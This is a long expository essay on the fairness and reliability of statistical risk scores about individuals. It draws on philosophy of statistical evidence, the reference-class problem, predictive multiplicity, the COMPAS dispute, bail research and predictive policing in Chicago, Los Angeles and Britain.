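Schauer's 2003 book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, argues against a view many people would hold, that the court wrongs A because he has a right to be treated as an individual. His later article counts the book among the rare defences of the statistical conclusion. Schauer argues that all judgement relies on generalisation. A court believes the woman who saw A on the fence because people with good eyesight, standing nearby in daylight, are usually right about such things, which is a statistic about other witnesses. If evidence about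 other people were always unfair, no court could convict anyone, so critics have to explain what is wrong with particular generalisations.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accepts much of this in *We Are All Different* (2011). He suggests that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, whether or not it is statistical. On this account, the right to be treated as an individual allows statistical predictions unless they neglect such information. A university that predicted dropout from students' postcodes and ignored the marks in its own files would fail this standard. A model that used everything on file might meet it more easily than a tutor who had only five minutes.

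Benjamin Eidelson's version, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), is more demanding. It requires decision-makers to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used their autonomy to shape their life, and to avoid predicting the person's choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose. A's habit of paying at earlier rodeos would matter because it shows something he did. A defendant's past offences are also his own doing, but his father's prison record is not. Eidelson's view can therefore explain why people object to using family background as a feature even when it makes a model more accurate.

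Insurance is a problem for this view. Insurers charge young drivers more, though nobody chooses their age, and few people think the higher price insults the young. Eidelson could reply that a new driver has no record for the insurer to consult, and that the price does not imply that the driver cannot drive carefully. But a first-time defendant has no record either, and a high score based on his age could keep him in jail. If that seems worse, the reason may be more the harm of being jailed than the use of statistics.

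Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even before anyone acts on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), she considers someone who infers from a diner's race that he will tip badly. She argues that the believer wrongs the diner even if statistics support the belief and the diner does tip badly.

A real incident shows why this view has some appeal, although the belief involved was false. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a story from the Black historian John Hope Franklin. He was walking through his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, but few of its members were. Roth and Tolbert argue that she used the evidence poorly, since every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not. Basu's view implies that Franklin would have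 had a complaint even if the woman had only thought he was an attendant and said nothing.

Critics of this view reply that people don't choose their beliefs and shouldn't have to ignore evidence. Basu answers in part that moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs. Software holds no beliefs, so only an official who accepts its output could wrong the person in this way. DWP doesn't tell officials which benefit requests its model referred. This may prevent the wrong, since an official who doesn't know about the flag has no reason to think worse of the claimant, but the claimant may still wait longer for the money.

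### What "your risk" refers to

A label that says whether A paid can be checked against what A did, but if a person is given a 30 per cent risk of re-arrest, neither re-arrest nor its absence would show that 30 was the right number for him. Forecasters can check the number only against a group of people, and everyone belongs to many groups. A person's probability changes with the group chosen, and the data don't determine which group is correct. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that theories of probability either face some version of it or leave it unclear why probability should guide anybody's decisions.

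Roth and Tolbert illustrate it with a variant of the rodeo from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Ten of the 1,000 spectators are scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. In their telling just 10 people paid in all, but those numbers would prove that Alfred was one of them, because nine scouts and two Canadians fit into ten payers only if somebody is both. With 20 payers the puzzle works:

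| Group that includes Alfred | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|
| All spectators | 98% |
| Scouts | 10% |
| Canadians | 33% |

Alfred is the only member of the narrowest group, Canadian scouts, so that group has nobody else to learn from. Machine learning groups people automatically and by many more facts, so the choice of group is still there but harder to see.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the common claim that a risk score "means the same thing" for everyone if it is calibrated within each group. Suppose a model gives each of 200 defendants, 100 men and 100 women, a 30 per cent risk of re-arrest. Police later re-arrest 30 of the men and 30 of the women, so the score is calibrated for both sexes. But half of each sex have jobs, and police re-arrest 10 of the 100 people with jobs and 50 of the 100 without. A man with a job could reasonably ask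 why his risk is put at 30 per cent and not 10, and telling him that the model is calibrated for men does not answer him. A developer cannot fix this by checking calibration in every possible group. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor could pass, because the people an imperfect model gets wrong are themselves a group.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem", because users can choose a method that is calibrated on the groups they care about. That is enough for an insurer, which needs accurate totals. But a defendant and a court may care about different groups, in which case someone still has to choose which groups to use.

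The same looseness appears when developers train more than one model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls it predictive multiplicity when competing models perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. Models can also assign very different probabilities even when their final decisions match. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that agree on every yes-or-no answer, although one gives a particular case a probability of 9.3 per cent and the other 40.0 per cent.

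In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict which applicants a selective American university would admit. They used the same method and the same kinds of information for both, but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate. Yet when they sorted 19,545 new applicants into ten bands by predicted chance of admission, the two models put 73 per cent of them in different bands. Many of these differences were only one band, but about 41 per cent of all applicants moved by two bands or more.

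Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Where the models disagreed, showing the better score raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be luck. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' judgement largely offset the arbitrary differences. This is encouraging, though the margin of error allows for an effect of about one percentage point, which would be substantial for applicants whose chances were only around 4 per cent. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider. If someone decided from the score alone, the difference would affect the applicant in full.

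Models can also agree more often than these results suggest. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess how likely inmates are to return to prison. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same answer for 91 per cent of people. But for about 30 per cent, at least one of the 78 gave a different answer from the others, and most of these people were close to the cutoff.

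Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

| | One model (average of ten runs) | Lowest score from 78 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Wrongly labelled, among people who did not return to prison | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Missed, among people who did return | 17.0% | 31.1% |

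The policy spares many people a false label but misses more of those who do return to prison. Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the models' tendency to overestimate risk, because for recent years the researchers could train only on people who had already gone back to prison. A higher cutoff on a single model might also have corrected some of that overestimate. The argument from doubt also depends on what the score is for. If a high score led to an offer of coaching, giving people the benefit of the doubt would mean using the highest score.

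Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about large systems. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 people a risk of 20 per cent and another gives them 40 per cent. If the predicted event then happens to 300 of them, the developer can correct both estimates to 30 per cent. Repeating the process removes large disagreements about large numbers of people. Better models may also help. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical tasks, found that models with more capacity disagreed less because they were more accurate. But Roth and Tolbert do not claim to have solved the problem for one person. Two corrected models could both give Alfred 30 per cent and both leave out the fact that matters most about him. They could also agree perfectly on who will be arrested when the court wanted to know who will commit a crime.

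"Your risk is 30 per cent" is therefore short for something like "of the people this model treats as similar to you, about 30 in 100 were re-arrested". An institution could give people the longer version and tell them how much their scores vary across equally good models. Somebody whose scores range from 28 to 32 per cent has less reason to call the number arbitrary than somebody whose scores range from 9 to 40 per cent. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about how those systems perform for specific individuals, and that disagreement between models is a suitable way to measure this.

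### A predictor that never errs

A machine that was never wrong about anyone would give only forecasts of 0 or 100 per cent, so it would be calibrated for every group. Two such machines would always agree, so there would be no predictive multiplicity. The reference-class problem would also disappear, because a person's risk would be their own and would not depend on which group they were placed in.

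The machine would also remove most of the complaint in the rodeo case. It would identify the 501 people who climbed the fence, so nobody would have to pay twice. If A had paid, it would have cleared him, which the attendance figures could not do. It would satisfy Lippert-Rasmussen's test, since no further information could improve the answer, and a belief based on it would meet even Basu's higher standard of evidence. A might still want a hearing at which the organisers had to explain their case, but he could not say that they had judged him by other people's conduct.

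Eidelson's concern about choice still applies when the machine forecasts what someone will do. Suppose it is certain that a man will commit an assault next month if he stays free. If the police detain him today, they detain him for a choice he has not yet made and may not have considered. Some people would accept this to prevent a murder but not to prevent a shoplifting, which suggests that the objection can be outweighed. Detaining him also makes it impossible to find out whether he would have committed the assault, so the public would have to trust that the machine was right in the cases where its forecast led to someone's detention.

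Even a gender classifier that always matched people's own answers, and so never misgendered anybody, would take away their control over who learns their gender and when. A camera in a shop could reveal that a teenager is trans before she has told her parents, just as a flawless sexual-orientation classifier could expose a gay man. Dong and Wang give the example of an oppressive state that uses an algorithm to correctly identify the people it intends to mistreat, who would be safer if the algorithm made mistakes.

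## Deciding about people by predicted outcome

Many institutions make decisions about people by forecasting what those people will do. Wang and colleagues named this practice predictive optimization. The term covers systems that use machine learning to forecast a future outcome for an individual, when that forecast guides a decision about the same individual.

They use college admissions to show what counts as predictive optimization. A college that admits everyone above a set test score is following a rule that people wrote. A model that imitates past admissions officers' judgement doesn't forecast anything. But a college that forecasts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest forecasts is practising predictive optimization. DWP's fraud model falls outside the definition because it estimates whether a claim is fraudulent now. Software that sends police patrols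 to particular streets also falls outside it, because it makes decisions about places rather than people.

Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible applications. They then examined eight that were widespread and had serious consequences. One was COMPAS, which American courts use to assess defendants. Another was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The developers of the eight systems commonly claimed that they were accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues list seven flaws that undermine these claims and that a redesign cannot easily remove:

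1. A good forecast may not lead to a good decision.
2. The target variable may not match the construct, as with health spending and illness.
3. The people a model scores may differ from the people it learned from.
4. Social outcomes are only partly predictable.
5. Performance can differ between groups in ways that no algorithm can fix.
6. People cannot effectively contest the result.
7. People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

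### From a forecast to a decision

Knowing that two students are equally likely to drop out may not tell a college how to help them. One may be failing mathematics, while the other is planning to move to another city. A tutor could keep the first student enrolled, but not the second.

Forecasting can also narrow the options an institution considers. Courts forecast who will miss a hearing so that judges can decide whom to detain or how much bail to set. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced missed appearances. A court that only asked who was likely to miss a hearing would not have discovered this.

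Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that some decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella does not affect the weather. Their main real-world example was hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They calculated that reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year among older Americans, and would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived.

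Wang and colleagues object that almost four people would lose their operation by mistake for every futile one avoided. This count leaves out the patients who would get those operations instead. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each group would benefit from a new joint, which a forecast of death does not measure. Wang and colleagues accept that their objection would be weaker if surgeons reallocated only the riskiest 1 per cent of operations.

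A model can also fail when it is used on a new population. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent re-offending is less than a tenth of the rate in the original data. Suppose that 10 in 100 people with a certain score were arrested for violence in the original data, but in a quiet county only 1 in 100 are. A judge there who detains everyone with that score will jail 99 people unnecessarily for each person who would have been arrested for violence, rather than the nine expected from the original data.

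The county could correct the percentages if it had enough local records, but missing outcomes are harder to deal with. Upstart, an online lender, knows only whether the people it lent to repaid their loans. HireVue trains its models on people employers have already hired. Neither company's records show how the rejected applicants would have done.

People can't easily contest a score they don't know exists. Researchers found that a glitch had distorted some of the Allegheny tool's scores, but the families did not know about the errors and could not correct them. Wang and colleagues say that people need access to their data, an explanation of how the model used it, and a way to get the decision reviewed. Providing these takes staff time, which reduces the savings that make automation attractive. But a lender that automates three quarters of its decisions may still save money if few applicants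 appeal.

People who know how a model works may try to game it. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most can guess which answer will help them. A more troubling example is a proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life. Younger patients would tend to score higher, so people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to protect them for as long as possible. This was one reason the proposal failed.

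*When is automated decision making legitimate?* defines gaming as changing the facts a model uses without changing the outcome it forecasts. A borrower who opens an unnecessary store card to raise her credit score is gaming the lender, but one who pays off her debts is not, because she has become a safer customer. Institutions could prevent gaming by using only facts that people cannot change, such as age, but then nobody could improve their own prospects. Similarly, an explanation that helps applicants find mistakes may also help dishonest applicants invent better answers.

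### Failing on its own terms

Wang and colleagues looked for seven flaws in each of eight systems and found at least partial evidence in all 56 combinations, but the strength of that evidence varies. For Velogica, which scores life insurance applicants, the evidence for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to a lack of transparency and published research. That is a good reason to demand disclosure, but a company's secrecy does not prove that its product has a particular flaw. Their table also does not measure how much damage each flaw does.

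Wang and colleagues have changed their central claim about predictive optimization since the first version of their paper. In the 2022 abstract, they called it "presumptively illegitimate". In the 2024 journal abstract, they say instead that its problems cause it "to fail on its own terms". In a February 2023 draft, they made both claims and connected them, arguing that a system cannot be legitimate unless it at least achieves the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise.

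The newer claim is easier to test because a developer could answer it by publishing good results, whereas a presumption of illegitimacy applies before there are any results. The two claims are also separate, since a flawless forecast of assault would succeed on its own terms but might still be an illegitimate reason to detain anyone. In the 2024 abstract, developers must still justify deployment, so the practical demand has hardly changed. But a court or company can now accept the argument without first agreeing on a theory of legitimate authority.

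Tafani (2024), in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, makes the stronger claim that predictive optimization treats people like things and therefore has political properties that no improvement could remove. On this view, even a system that worked as promised would be a step away from liberalism, the rule of law and democracy. Tafani's further claim that these systems don't work is too sweeping, given the evidence on bail and student advising.

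### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that they will re-offend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants the police arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 and above as "higher risk" and reports these results:

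| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Re-arrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not re-arrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those re-arrested | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Both descriptions of the data were correct.

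*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the overall re-arrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error changes the first two rows but has little effect on the last two, which were the basis of the accusation.

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose a court uses a model to score two groups of 100 people each. The police will re-arrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80 per cent of the people who will be re-arrested, and 80 per cent of the people it flags will be re-arrested.

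| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be re-arrested | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Will not be re-arrested | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who will not be re-arrested. It is four times as high in group A, although precision and recall are the same in both groups. Group A has more correct flags, so at the same precision it also has more wrong ones, and it has fewer people who will not be re-arrested.

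Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, where p is the base rate:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and recall, their false positive rates must differ unless all of the flags are correct or none are. A court could equalise the false positive rates by flagging 12 more people in group B who will not be re-arrested. This would raise group B's rate to 20 per cent, but only half of its flags would then be correct. Alternatively, the court could lower group A's rate to 5 per cent and keep the same precision, but it would then flag only 10 of the 50 people in that group who will be re-arrested.

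Which disparity matters most depends on what the court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a policy under which high-risk people get a longer penalty. If Broward County, for example, held everyone rated higher risk for 30 days and released the rest, Black defendants who were not re-arrested would spend an average of about 13 days in jail, and white defendants seven. If a higher-risk rating instead led to an offer of drug treatment, white defendants would be more likely to miss treatment they needed, because COMPAS more often wrongly rated them low risk.

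The base rates also measure arrests rather than crimes. If the police caught a larger share of Black offenders than of white ones, the real difference in offending would be smaller than the table shows. Equal precision would then mean only that the score predicted arrests equally well for both groups.

### What a fairness audit leaves open

Critics worry that a debate about error rates assumes that courts should be scoring people at all. A court could bring the false positive rates for two groups to 20 per cent and still jail one in five of the people who would have stayed out of trouble. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* argues that using pretrial scores to detain people for characteristics outside their control, or for past decisions unrelated to the current charge, departs from ordinary legal standards, but that most of the debate has been about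 bias. The organisation fears that collecting more data on race would draw still more attention to bias, the problem that looks solvable.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that many firms have adopted the language of fairness because they can equalise decisions between groups relatively easily, without having to defend the practice of deciding by prediction. Wang and colleagues describe statistical fairness criteria as diagnostics, which can reveal symptoms of injustice but do not fix its causes.

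But diagnostics are useful. Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of the health-cost software exposed its faulty target variable, which nobody could have found by debating the legitimacy of risk scores in general. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that predictive optimization can make discrimination easier to see because it requires explicit rules. Journalists can also request and check the score that software gave each defendant, but they have no comparable record of a judge's prejudice.

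### Clinicians and formulas

Abolishing a score usually returns the decision to a person, and people have a poor record as forecasters. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts with simple statistical rules, on questions such as which students would do well and which prisoners would break parole. The rules did as well or better in almost every study. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a review of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. Statistical methods were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and professionals in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the rest. On average, the statistical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate.

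One explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a tired or distracted professional may not. But professionals can notice things that a formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight. A friend who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. However, professionals tend to see such exceptions where there are none, and so override the formula too often.

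*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, also notes that statistical risk tools tend to be more accurate than professionals. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice forecast re-offending about as accurately as COMPAS did. A simple formula that used two facts about each defendant also did about as well, although COMPAS had access to 137. This fits Meehl's findings, because many of the formulas that beat professionals were simple too. The evidence against unaided judgement therefore supports using some consistent rule much more strongly than it supports buying a complex model.

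### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence for machine learning in court comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They studied more than 750,000 bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates. They then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. This policy reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges had. It could instead jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed court dates. The researchers also found that the policy could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in detention.

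These figures have a serious problem because they rely on an estimate of whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released. The researchers based that estimate on released defendants with similar records, but judges see things that the records omit. If a judge jailed a man because he said in court that he would never come back, his record would make him look safer than he was.

Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who got similar cases because courts assigned them more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and use the model to choose ten of them to jail, leaving 80 free, as the strict judge did. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model chose the extra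 ten better than the strict judge did.

The model did better in this comparison, which is strong evidence that the judges misjudged risk. But the method tests only the model's choice of additional people to jail. It can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even the lenient judges had detained, so the forecast of 41.9 per cent fewer people in jail still depends partly on estimates.

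The simulation also assumes that the model makes the decisions, whereas real judges can ignore a score. In 2017, New Jersey nearly eliminated cash bail and required judges to consider a risk assessment, but left the final decision to them. Liu and colleagues point out that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from the effects of the bail reforms that accompany them. They cite some evidence that scores have made judges more lenient, but also widespread doubt about whether the tools safely reduce detention.

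Even so, the study undermines any defence of the old system as the neutral alternative. Judges were already sorting defendants by risk, and a defendant's freedom depended partly on which judge heard the case. Critics who would leave the decision to judges have to explain why a judge's inconsistent and usually unrecorded forecast is more acceptable than a written one. Accuracy alone does not favour the judge, but critics may have another reason, for instance that a defendant can argue with a judge in court.

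### Better forecasts or more places

An office that can help only some of the people who need it could improve its forecasts or help more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) began the formal study of this choice. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applies it to programmes that look for the people in greatest need. Its "prediction-access ratio" is the gain from a small increase in the number of people an office can screen, divided by the gain from an equal increase in the forecasts' accuracy, measured by R². If the ratio is 2, the extra capacity is worth up to twice the price of the extra accuracy.

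Suppose 200 of 1,000 jobseekers are in greatest need, and an employment office has enough staff to interview 200 people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' formula, which assumes that outcomes and errors follow a bell curve, gives these results:

| Policy | People in greatest need whom the office finds |
|---|---|
| Interview 200 at random | 40 |
| Interview 200 using a model with an R² of 0.25 | 87 |
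| Improve the model's R² to 0.45 | 109 |
| Keep the first model and interview 400 | 138 |

The first model more than doubles the number of people found. After that, doubling the number of interviews helps more than twice as much as the improvement in accuracy. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because small improvements in accuracy matter most when an office can barely forecast, or when its forecasts are nearly perfect and it has just enough places for everyone in need. Most real programmes are somewhere between the two.

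They found a similar pattern in the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. About 15 per cent of the jobseekers' spells of unemployment lasted over a year. The model had an R² of 0.15. If an employment office had interviewed the tenth of jobseekers with the longest forecast unemployment, it would have found 28 per cent of the long-term cases. Interviewing a quarter would have found 56 per cent, and interviewing about 40 per cent would have found three quarters. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper did 1 to 8 per cent worse than the complex model, and an office could make up the difference with a few more interviews.

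The recommendation can reverse if new software costs little and caseworkers are expensive, because better prediction may then be the sensible purchase even when extra interviews would find more people. The calculation also assumes that interviewing someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an offer of coaching, but expanding capacity in a bail system would mean building more jail cells.

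Sometimes an institution can direct help well without scoring individuals. If most struggling pupils attend the same few schools, a district can help them by funding those schools for everyone. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole units, such as schools, only when the units differ little from one another and the budget is large. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites evidence that Wisconsin's early warning system for schools could deliver much of its value without individual forecasts. These findings don't rule out individual scores, but before buying them an agency should check how well it could direct help by school or neighbourhood alone.

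### Rules that come with reasons

Meehl and Kleinberg compared formulas with individual professionals. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue that this is often the wrong comparison, because employers, lenders and universities rarely let one person decide as they see fit. They use written criteria, several people with set roles, and sometimes an appeal procedure to guard against individuals' inconsistency and prejudice. Replacing such a bureaucracy with a model may remove these protections as well as the human error.

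Barocas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of arbitrary decision, following Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. One kind is inconsistent, as when a coach picks runners by speed one day and on a whim the next. The other is consistent but has no good reason behind it, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. A learned rule avoids inconsistency, and it seems to guarantee good reasons because it uses a fact only if that fact helps to predict the target.

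Suppose a coach uses a model to pick fast runners. Runners with bigger feet tend to be faster, and the only shop in town sells small shoes in red and large shoes in blue. Shoe colour would then predict speed reliably, and the model might well use it. But the coach would have no sensible reason to give a fast runner who was rejected for wearing red shoes. If the shop changed its stock, the rule would stop working, and the coach might not know why.

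Officials who write a rule by hand debate which facts should count and how much, while those who train a model debate mainly what it should predict and leave the rest to the computer. Having to choose what to predict can make their aims clearer. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, usually without explaining why. If the authorities had to choose an outcome to predict, they would have to say openly whether they wanted to reward service or relieve hardship.

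An official with two goals has more trouble, because a single prediction target has to combine them. Wang and colleagues give the example of the first Covid vaccines in the United States. Officials used broad categories such as age and occupation rather than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death, and they put healthcare workers near the front partly to recognise the danger those workers had already faced. People could understand these categories, object to them and work out roughly when their turn would come. A personal risk score might have saved more lives per dose, but most people would have had to wait for a notification they could neither anticipate nor dispute.

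Written rules can be just as rigid once a computer applies them. In one American system for allocating home care, which used no machine learning, assessors recorded whether a person had any foot problems. One assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. Almost any caseworker with the power to depart from the form would have seen the mistake.

Zezulka and Genin argue that a prediction used to allocate social goods must be able to serve as a public reason, one that people can broadly accept as a plausible basis for action. An accurate prediction does not always meet this standard. Many American states limit car insurers' use of events such as the death of a spouse or child in setting prices. A bereaved driver may have less money and so be more likely to claim for a minor accident, but legislators decided that insurers should not charge her more for that reason.

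## Suspicion scores in policing, border control and welfare

An official who investigates someone because of a score owes that person a reason, which is usually that they resemble people who broke the rules before. That may justify a closer look at a form, but it is a much weaker reason to search a car or stop a family's benefits. Police forces, border agencies and welfare offices have used scores for all three purposes.

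### The case for looking where the trouble is

A few places and a small share of people account for much of the crime, so supporters of forecasting argue that police who know where to look can prevent more harm with the same staff. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) makes this case cautiously. It treats forecasting as a natural extension of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers in the few locations with the most crime and has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. It calls the results of other uses of forecasting more mixed.

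Violence is also concentrated among a small share of people. In 2014 the sociologists Andrew Papachristos and Christopher Wildeman studied a Chicago community in which 41 per cent of gun homicides took place within a network of people linked by arrests. The network made up about 4 per cent of the population.

Suppose a district of 100,000 people has 50 killings a year, and 20 of the victims belong to a network of 4,000. Someone in the network is 16 times as likely to be killed as someone outside it, yet 3,980 of the 4,000 will not be killed that year. A city with counselling or help with moving house to offer has good reason to start with these people, but a police officer who treats each of them as a likely killer will nearly always be wrong.

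### Chicago's list

Chicago's police tried to use this kind of research in 2013, when they piloted the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by how many homicide victims they were connected to through shared arrests. The department gave local commanders the top 426 names, with little guidance on what to do about them.

In 2016, Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published an evaluation comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it. The listed people were just as likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, so the pilot had not protected them. But police arrested them for shootings at nearly three times the rate of the comparison group. The evaluators suspected that officers had used the list to look for suspects after a shooting.

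Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the study period had been on the list, so it missed over 99 per cent of them. Three deaths among the 426 people listed is nearly 50 times the city's average rate, which suggests the list did pick out people in unusual danger, but three deaths are too few to rely on.

The department replied that it had since improved the model. A later version scored people from 0 to 500, using facts such as their age at their latest arrest and how often they had been shot. In 2016 the police announced that more than 70 per cent of that year's shooting victims had been on the list. The length of the list makes that figure less impressive, since the scores that the department later released covered nearly 400,000 people in a city of 2.7 million.

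The police stopped using the scores in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general criticised the scores' reliability and the training of the officers who used them, and said people could suffer for arrests that had never led to a conviction.

The list failed mostly because of how police responded to it. The category it predicted made this worse. The later model forecast whether someone would be a "party to violence", which could mean getting shot or being arrested for shooting someone else, so officers could not tell from the score whether a person needed protecting or stopping. Papachristos himself argued in 2016 that the department should treat the people on its list as potential victims. Even a more accurate list would have done little to keep the people on it alive when officers could offer them only a warning or an arrest.

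### Forecasting places

Forecasts about places do not name suspects. PredPol, the company whose algorithm Lum and Isaac applied to Oakland's drug records, used the type, time and location of past crimes to mark squares on a map, each 500 feet across. Officers were supposed to patrol those squares when they had time.

The best evidence for the method comes from trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, published in 2015 by George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded PredPol. The squares chosen by the algorithm contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by a professional analyst. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm were associated with a 7.4 per cent fall in crime, while patrols that followed the analyst had no significant effect. However, RAND's trial of a different forecasting system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in property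 crime.

Results could look much worse in ordinary use. In 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news site, checked 23,631 forecasts that the company had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under half a per cent, matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. For burglary, the rate was about 0.1 per cent.

Burglaries are rare in any one small square during any one shift, so even software that did better than guessing could have a low hit rate. Patrols can also lower the hit rate by preventing the predicted crimes. But a Plainfield police captain told the reporters that his department had hardly used the forecasts, so deterrence cannot explain much here. An officer who followed the forecasts would have spent nearly every shift in a square where no crime was about to happen.

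Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and the company, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed in 2023. In Plainfield the problem was inaccurate forecasts, and better accuracy would have made the product more useful. Even accurate predictions of drug offences would have relied on faulty data, because police discover these offences mostly where they already patrol.

### Britain's homicide research

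In 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch disclosed that the British government had been trying to predict who would kill someone. Statewatch's *UK: Ministry of Justice secretly developing 'murder prediction' system* draws on documents the group obtained under freedom of information law. The Ministry of Justice started the project in January 2023 with the Home Office and police in Manchester and London.

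The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023) describes the project less dramatically. The ministry's analysts studied people who had a conviction before 2015 and a full risk assessment from the probation or prison service. They wanted to know whether newer techniques would predict serious reoffending better than the logistic regression that officials already use, and whether local police data would help. Both questions are sensible, since elaborate models often add little to simple ones. The ministry promised that the work was for research only and would not affect any individual.

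Statewatch doubts that the work will remain purely research. *Can governments stop killings before they happen* (Desmarais, 2025) compares the ministry's assurance with its data protection assessment, which says that a final report was planned to discuss future operational use. The two statements are compatible, because a study can be harmless to its subjects and still lead to a tool that affects other people.

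Statewatch and the ministry also disagree about whose data the ministry used. Statewatch reports that Manchester's police shared information on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people, and that the ministry expected "health markers" such as addiction and self-harm to be strong predictors. ZME Science's *UK is testing a murder prediction tool and it's seriously alarming* repeats a quote from The Guardian in which a ministry spokesperson described the data as about convicted offenders. The two accounts may differ partly because someone with a conviction can also appear in police files as a victim.

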